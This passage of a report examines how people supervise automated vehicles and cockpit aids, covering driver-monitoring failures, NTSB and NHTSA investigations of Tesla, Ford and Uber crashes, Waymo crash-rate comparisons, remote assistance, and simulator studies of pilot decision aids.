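Ian Reagan of IIHS and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. Half drove a Volvo with lane centring. These drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, by the end of the month as at the start. The group of ten was small, but Cicchino lists several other studies of everyday driving in which people looked away more often, or for longer, with partial automation on.

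Drivers also adapt to the reminders that are supposed to keep them attentive. In another month-long study by IIHS and MIT, 14 people drove a Tesla whose Autopilot prompted them to nudge the steering wheel when it detected no force from their hands. Over the weeks, they responded faster, so the reminders escalated less often. They also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the reminders. They seem to have learned how much attention the car required and given it about that much.

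In an IIHS survey, regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

Another MIT group got a more reassuring result. Lex Fridman and colleagues filmed Tesla owners over many months and reported in 2019 that the drivers took over from Autopilot in time when they met difficult situations. But those situations were fairly frequent, which may have kept the drivers alert. The same people might do worse with a system that needed their help once a year, as Bainbridge's argument about automation implies.

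More distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. If the car holds its lane and its distance while the driver reads a message, the glance may be less dangerous than it would be in manual driving. It becomes more dangerous when the automation can't handle a hazard, such as a stationary car approached at 75 mph. IIHS reported in August 2026 that police reports usually leave out drivers' phone use, so crash statistics are of limited help in weighing these effects.

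### The paid supervisor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber eventually wanted the software to do all of the driving, but during testing a paid operator had to watch and intervene when necessary, as the driver of a Level 2 car must. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

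The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.

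Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that system on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched off a working safety system to test a replacement for the driver, and was relying on the operator to compensate.

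The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. The car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

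### How a car checks that the driver is watching

The oldest method of driver monitoring measures the slight twisting force that hands exert on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but relaxed hands may not register, some drivers have defeated it by hanging weights on the wheel, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, the sensor detected his hands for 25 seconds.

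Newer cars have a camera aimed at the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of the head and eyes. In the Mach-E, the camera sits on the steering column. When the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds, the car gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows to about 6 mph or stops.

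This system failed to detect a driver's distraction before a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024. A Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at almost 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. During the last five seconds, in which the Ford covered 167 metres, its driver mostly looked at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

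The software worked as Ford had designed it. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for almost five seconds, glance up briefly and repeat this indefinitely, with their eyes off the road about 96 percent of the time. In five seconds, the car would also have travelled farther than its stopping distance, which it would have covered in 3.6 seconds without braking.

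A week later, a Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, probably by a phone. The camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. This crash is weaker evidence about automation, because a drunk, speeding driver might well have crashed without it. In both crashes, the vehicle in front of the Ford swerved round the obstacle at the last moment, and the Ford's emergency braking did not activate.

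The investigators blamed overreliance on the automation in both crashes, but they also criticised the design. They want Ford to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, recognise phones in the driver's line of sight, and prevent drivers from using BlueCruise when emergency braking is switched off. They also want tighter limits on the speeds BlueCruise allows.

Ford had some early evidence that people would misunderstand this kind of system. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes an early trial in which Ford had people use Super Cruise for comparison. 80 percent of them missed important warning cues when the system disengaged. Ford says that it then improved its displays and the wording of its alerts, and that it has seen no sign of confusion since the launch.

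### Does monitoring prevent crashes?

IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in 2024. When a driver looks away or has no hands ready to steer, the car must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or start to slow down, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. The ratings also cover whether the system works when the driver is not wearing a seat belt or has switched off emergency braking. Of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

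Lexus Teammate, from the carmaker that had also proposed Guardian, was the only system rated acceptable. When a test driver looked away with both hands occupied, it gave an alert after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Ford's systems also met all the timing requirements for reminders, although their overall ratings were poor. The San Antonio driver still received no alert, because he never looked away for long enough at a time. A test in which the driver looks away continuously cannot detect that weakness.

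Better alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road and their hands back to the wheel, but it is much less certain whether this prevents crashes. Super Cruise has monitored drivers' faces since its launch, yet the comparison of General Motors cars showed no clear effect on crashes. That comparison tested the automation and the monitoring together. To isolate the effect of the monitoring, researchers would have to compare cars with the same automation but different monitors.

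An experiment published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018 gives reason for caution. On a test track, 76 people supervised a very reliable car until it failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, 28 percent of them hit the obstacle while looking at it, and many explained that they had expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking therefore can't establish whether they are prepared to act.

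Letting drivers share the steering may help keep them engaged. BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes a small correction within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports on a survey of 1,260 owners, in which those whose cars allowed corrections were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in demanding situations. However, people who like to steer may have chosen those cars, and both fatal Ford crashes involved a system that allows such corrections.

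### The Tesla investigations

The NTSB has found that Autopilot was in use during several fatal crashes since Williston. In 2018 a Model X steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. In 2019 a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, drove under a crossing lorry, much as the car in Williston had. After Williston, the board had asked carmakers to restrict each system to the kinds of road it was designed for, but Tesla had not done so.

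NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can press a manufacturer for a recall and order one if necessary. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras because Tesla stopped using radar in 2021. It is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust degrades the picture. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes any recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency planned to examine six more incidents, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA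 sur le FSD de Tesla*.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla improved the detection software after the fatal crash, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine cases, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. These failures are especially hard for a supervising driver to handle, because the system gives little or no warning that it can no longer detect the road properly.

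A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million Teslas and reports of FSD running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA had 62 complaints by December 2025. Tesla responds to such allegations by saying it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Many drivers involved in accidents told regulators that the car had given them no warning. NHTSA is also investigating BlueCruise and has received more than 2,000 reports of problems from Ford drivers, about three dozen of which involved crashes.

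More fatal Tesla crashes came to light in late 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another, in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases from federal records. A crash that happened with a system on was not necessarily caused by it. Tesla had the explanations redacted, so outsiders cannot judge whether the software, the driver or somebody else was at fault.

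The NTSB wants NHTSA to require every new car with partial automation to record whether the automation, emergency braking and driver monitoring were working. The car would also have to notify its maker after a serious crash. Combined with mileage for each type of road, the records would let researchers compare crash rates in the same cars with the system on and off. Researchers could not make that comparison in any of the studies of Nissans and BMWs.

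## Is a vehicle safer with no human driver?

Waymo's driverless cars have about 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers around them on city streets in five American cities. Researchers outside the company have found similar reductions. This is the best evidence that replacing the driver can make travel safer, but it comes from one company's cars in places with almost no snow. The evidence is much weaker for deaths, and even weaker for driverless trucks.

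### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated driving systems. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

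The benchmark for human drivers uses police records and traffic counts from the same counties. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude motorways. They count the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes, because a fleet's rate is also a rate per vehicle. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

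The researchers then adjust the human benchmark in two ways. They raise its injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of crashes with injuries. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

Waymo (2026) updated this comparison in September with data up to the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77.

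| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, again compared with an unadjusted benchmark.

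Rear-end collisions fell least, probably because the car behind often causes them and a human is usually driving it. The figures for pedestrians stand out most when compared with those for protective systems. In the PARTS study, emergency braking prevented less than a tenth of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

The reduction has also lasted as the fleet has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 83 percent fewer airbag crashes over Waymo's first 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco.

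### What researchers outside Waymo found

The most useful check comes from the insurers' institute, IIHS, whose research chief praises Waymo's openness on the company's website. In *Rise of the machines*, a study not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did not adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. Instead, they read the reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police to each one, trying to ignore the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. Only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard, even with doubtful cases included.

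Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 percent (60 to 75) lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, though Waymo had only two such crashes there.

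A pooled figure can mislead if a fleet drives mostly in safer cities, but the mix of cities does not explain Waymo's result. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 192 crashes over the same miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

The two human benchmarks for San Francisco are far apart. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's covers the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's benchmark matches its driving more closely but depends more on modelling. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city against its own benchmark and 76 percent fewer against the IIHS one. The advantage is large either way, but its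 exact size is uncertain.

Both independent checks also have to rely on crash reports written by the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the reports into types. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The model classified only seven of these correctly, apparently because it followed the company's framing. For rear-end crashes, Jang used the recorded points of contact instead, and found that driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

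A car that brakes unexpectedly could produce the same ratio because other vehicles would hit it more often. The IIHS figures make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven ones, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 14 percent of fairly serious crashes when the driverless vehicle was empty, 44 percent when it was occupied and 66 percent when the vehicle was human-driven. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because it shows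 that the cars avoid hard impacts as well as injuries.

Empty driving also makes the reduction in injury crashes smaller per passenger mile than per vehicle mile. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty (an invented figure), each mile with a passenger would require two miles of driving, and 82 percent fewer injury crashes per vehicle mile would become 64 percent fewer per passenger mile. That would still be a large reduction for someone who would otherwise have driven.

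### Against newer cars and better drivers

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in general and with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. That was 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers in general, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newer cars. The difference was therefore almost as large when people drove newer cars. However, two injury claims are a small sample, and not all of the newer cars had good emergency braking.

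Both groups of human drivers included impaired and distracted people, and Teoh and colleagues point out that a vehicle with a lower crash rate than people is not necessarily "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

One way to compare automated and human drivers is to estimate how a human would have done in the same crash. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model and doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

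### Have there been enough miles to judge deaths?

Traffic crashes in the United States killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven in 2024, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* finds no lasting improvement in that rate since 2014. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its death rate at 3/N, so a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it has a lower rate. Waymo's cars passed that distance in the first half of 2026, but people had already died in crashes involving them.

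There have been at least two such crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing driver struck him and fled, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). A human ran into the Waymo in both cases, but the crashes still have to count because the statistics for human drivers also include drivers whom somebody else hit.

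The figure of 1.2 is also the wrong benchmark, since it counts people killed on all roads, including motorways. In Teoh and colleagues' data, which allow a closer comparison, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

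Two fatal crashes instead of six is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. With two events, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, so the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 6.3/271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. Waymo would have to reach about 286 million miles without a third fatal crash for that limit to fall below the human rate.

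Waymo may already have driven the required distance. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in the following six months. At that rate, it would need less than one more month to cover the difference. A third fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 350 million miles.

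Deaths also may not follow the same pattern as lesser injuries. Waymo has had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected, a drop of 95 percent. Two fatal crashes compared with six expected would be a drop of only two-thirds, though chance could easily explain the difference with counts this small. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations help explain how the cars might save lives, but Waymo ran this one on its own system.

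### Other companies, motorways and bad weather

Waymo's record does not show that another company's cars would do as well. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco, where both were running Level 4 cars with the state's permission. Waymo had about 14 crashes of any kind per million driverless miles, while Cruise had about 59 under its first permit and 64 under its second. Cruise had covered less than a million miles, but a fourfold difference is too large to be explained by chance.

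Cruise's crashes were also more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 35 percent of them to the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. They could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they had no suitable mileage data for any company except Waymo. American law requires operators to report crashes but not the distance they drive.

Driverless cars are mostly untested on motorways. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025 and paused the service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with roadworks. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, because the company has not driven enough motorway miles. Human drivers also crash less often on motorways, so the comparison there will take longer. Robotaxis often stop when their software cannot work out how to proceed, and a stationary car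 is far more dangerous on a motorway than on a street with a 25 mph limit.

None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, and only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. The human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day either. That probably makes Waymo look less safe by comparison if its taxis do more of their driving late at night, when people crash more often.

### Driverless trucks

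A loaded heavy truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage when it hits something. It also spends most of a long journey on the roads where robotaxis have the least experience. Aurora, the best-known developer of driverless trucks in the United States, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked for one. Aurora said the observer didn't drive.

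In early 2026 Aurora reported about 250,000 driverless miles and no collision for which its system was responsible. Even with no crashes of any kind over that distance, the true crash rate could be as high as 12 per million miles, by the rule of three. Human-driven heavy trucks have roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Aurora would need about two million miles without a crash to show that its trucks crash less often.

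Showing whether driverless trucks reduce deaths will take much longer. Heavy trucks are involved in about 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and showing that driverless trucks beat that rate would take some 170 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora had about 100 trucks in June 2026 and hoped for 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?* (2026). If each of 200 trucks drove 200,000 miles a year, which is possible when no driver has to sleep, the fleet would need more than four years to cover that distance. Until then, the argument that driverless trucks improve safety rests on simulations, track tests and each company's own safety case, which is why truckers' groups want someone outside the companies to check this evidence.

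### Stopped school buses

In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and the school district in Austin then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software update, which it had already installed on most of them. Austin's buses kept recording violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

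Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators in February that the company was working with the district to add new data to its system, Land Line reported. The first correction had not been enough. Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, around 40 million times a year in the United States, according to an estimate by school transport officials. Austin's school police said that about 98 percent of drivers ticketed for it never receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars, however, all run the same software, so a single fault can appear anywhere in the fleet, and each car keeps making the mistake until engineers find the right fix. They can then correct thousands of cars in days, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could match.

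### Fire engines and a pedestrian under a car

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which robotaxis got in its way, for example by stopping in front of a fire station or driving up to a fire hose. That month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and California told the company to halve its fleet. Waymo now trains fire crews to move its cars by hand and gives them a phone line to its staff. The fire department's count doesn't include mileage, so it doesn't show whether such cases have become rarer per mile driven.

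Cruise's worst failure came on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the car drove another 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She was seriously injured. A human driver would very probably have known she was under the car and not moved it.

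Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in the road blocks traffic and fire engines. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stopped after a collision like this one. If the cars apply that rule too readily, they will block the road more often.

Cruise did not operate long enough to test the balance. The company had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and California suspended its permits within the month. It later paid penalties over its incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

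### The people who still help

A driverless taxi service needs many workers to charge, clean and repair the cars, manage the fleet and talk to passengers. They also fetch cars that can't continue, and the crash data reflect this. In Jang's count, trucks towed only the automated vehicle after 791 crashes and the other party's vehicle after 159, although the automated vehicle was usually stationary. Operators often collect a car with little damage because it can't restart by itself. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid delivery drivers to close doors that passengers had left open.

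Remote assistants have the most direct influence on the driving. When one of Waymo's cars meets something it can't interpret, it can send an assistant pictures and a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the car's software determines whether to use the advice. Assistants do not steer or brake. Waymo says an outside audit found that its programme follows the industry's best practice.

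At the Senate hearing in February 2026, Peña disclosed that some of these assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey objected that people so far away were influencing cars on American roads. Waymo later told him that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. A connection delay matters less because the assistants don't steer, but an assistant abroad may not know local road signs or customs as well as an American driver does.

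With 43 cars each, the assistants can't watch the road for any of them. They respond only when a car requests help, so they don't provide human oversight. This avoids the boredom that makes automation hard to supervise, since every request is a real task. But it offers no protection when the software makes a mistake with high confidence. Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it, without waiting for human input, because its software had misinterpreted the collision.

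Having the car ask a remote human assistant for help doesn't always prevent mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The assistant had to answer quickly using only the car's images, whereas a driver in the street would have seen the whole scene.

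Remote assistance can also run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm. There were so many requests that the answers came late. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

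Suppose 70 assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants receive 50 a minute and the cars rarely wait. If a power cut makes 1,000 of those cars send a request every two minutes, the assistants receive 500 a minute from them, and the queue grows for as long as this continues. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less help, rather than by hiring enough assistants for the worst day.

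Outsiders can't yet tell how often a remote worker contributes to a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the federal reports use the same category for a worker who controls a vehicle from a distance and one who only responds to its queries. They want NHTSA to separate the two and to record who or what was driving immediately before the impact.

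## Which designs help people and automation work together safely?

In simulators, people have coped better with an automated system's mistakes when it gave them information early or regularly let them do the task themselves. They have coped worse when it gave them a finished answer, and offering several answers hasn't reliably fixed the problem. Most of the experiments were small and none counted accidents, so they are more useful for choosing designs to test in larger trials than for judging which designs make travel safer.

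### Helping a pilot choose an airport

The pilots' federations want AI systems to present options, show their reasoning and leave the choice to the pilot. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), including a researcher from Airbus, tested an aid much like this in *Beyond Recommendations*.

In the experiment, 32 professional pilots from German airlines flew an Airbus A320 on a desktop simulator, one at a time. A tablet beside them showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance. Eight pilots had only this table. Eight had software that ranked the airports once an emergency began and recommended up to three, using colours to show which criteria each airport failed. Another eight saw coloured hints about problems at the airports throughout the flight but got no recommendations. The last eight had the hints in normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.

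Each pilot dealt with three diversions. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software ranked Hanover first, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other Hamburg flights would also divert to Hanover, and the software did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| What the pilot had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
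|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

If the recommendations had made no difference, six or more of those seven mistakes would have fallen in the recommendation group about one time in 50. Eight pilots for each of the three AI versions are too few to rank them, because by the same test, chance would produce a gap like six against three about one time in six.

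The pilots with recommendations had most of what the federations ask for. They saw several options and how the software rated them, could change its criteria, and made the final choice. Six of the eight still chose an airport that most pilots with a plain table avoided. No group received a single recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether three options are better than one. But when all the options come from the same incomplete data, none of them accounts for what is missing.

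The colours also caused problems. Berlin was a good alternative, but the software marked its slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who had only the table barely mentioned the runways. Many of those with an AI version found the red hard to ignore, although they knew the runways were fine.

The aids did save time. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner, on average, than those with the table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was statistically borderline. Several had used the hints to pick an airport before anything went wrong, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan.

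More than half the pilots asked what the software's figures included, such as whether the fuel estimate already allowed for the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the AI worked. Developers can answer questions about the figures with a clear label, which is much easier than making every decision of a neural network traceable, as the federations want.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a commercial aid of this kind that is under development. It is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and is named after a routine that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. A useful trial would leave out an important fact, as Zhang and colleagues did, and count how many crews noticed.

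### Describing the problem or giving an order

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where it has formed may make things worse. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder used this problem to compare two kinds of display. In their study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a display that showed where the ice was, nine had one that showed what to do with the controls, and nine had neither.

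The display that gave commands and the one that gave descriptions both helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display. Wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. A command can still be the better choice when pilots have only seconds to act and the system is very rarely wrong, as with the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which also has to coordinate two aircraft.

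In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots use such an aid more sensibly if they know how likely it is to be right. They told 15 instructor pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed another 15 a display of the aid's confidence level that changed with conditions. Over 28 simulated approaches, the pilots with the changing display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more willing to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

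This result supports the federations' demand for a stated level of confidence. Pilots can use a figure for overall reliability to judge how often to trust the aid. With a display of changing confidence, they can also judge when to trust it, provided that the displayed confidence is usually higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong.

### Aids that speak up without being asked

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared an aid that gives warnings with one that answers questions. The 23 participants, most of them private pilots, flew a fully loaded light aircraft in a simulator, departing from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. One group had LISA, a program that compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short warnings. The other group could question a chatbot that had access to the aircraft's manuals and was built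 on Claude 3 Opus, a language model released in 2024.

On the first flight, the engine was delivering too little power, and the only sign was a slightly low reading on one instrument. Of the pilots with LISA, 80 percent abandoned the take-off. None of the pilots with the chatbot did, and all of them crashed. On the second flight, the engine worked normally, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a closed canyon. All the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, compared with 36 percent of those with the chatbot.

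Nine of the 11 pilots with the chatbot had stopped using it by the second flight, so the comparison was largely between LISA and no aid. The other two asked it about the flaps and got a wrong answer that contributed to their crashes. According to Arnold and colleagues, the answer matched a mistaken belief most pilots already held, so it removed a doubt that might have prevented the crashes.

LISA's developers built it from accident reports and then tested it on flights modelled on real accidents, which gave it an advantage that a real aid would not always have. The experiment shows that a timely warning about a known danger can help greatly, which is also why terrain warnings work. It doesn't show how LISA would handle a failure that nobody had recorded.

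An aid can also check a decision the crew has already made. Airlines tell crews to break off a landing and go around if the aircraft is still too fast, too high or badly aligned at a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, estimated that crews continue about 97 percent of these unstable approaches. SafeTeam, a European research project, built an assistant for these situations and tested it with several airline pilots in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The researchers reported that it improved safety, especially by getting pilots to go around more often when they should.

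Some of the pilots in the diversion experiment wanted to hear the software's choice only after making their own. One compared this with good practice between colleagues, because a first officer who hears the captain's preference first tends to agree with it. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments outside aviation in which people who decided before seeing the AI's answer relied less on wrong answers, but disliked working that way. Deciding first might also take longer in a cockpit, so it would suit a diversion caused by a closed airport better than one caused by a fire.

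### What trials of cockpit assistants have measured

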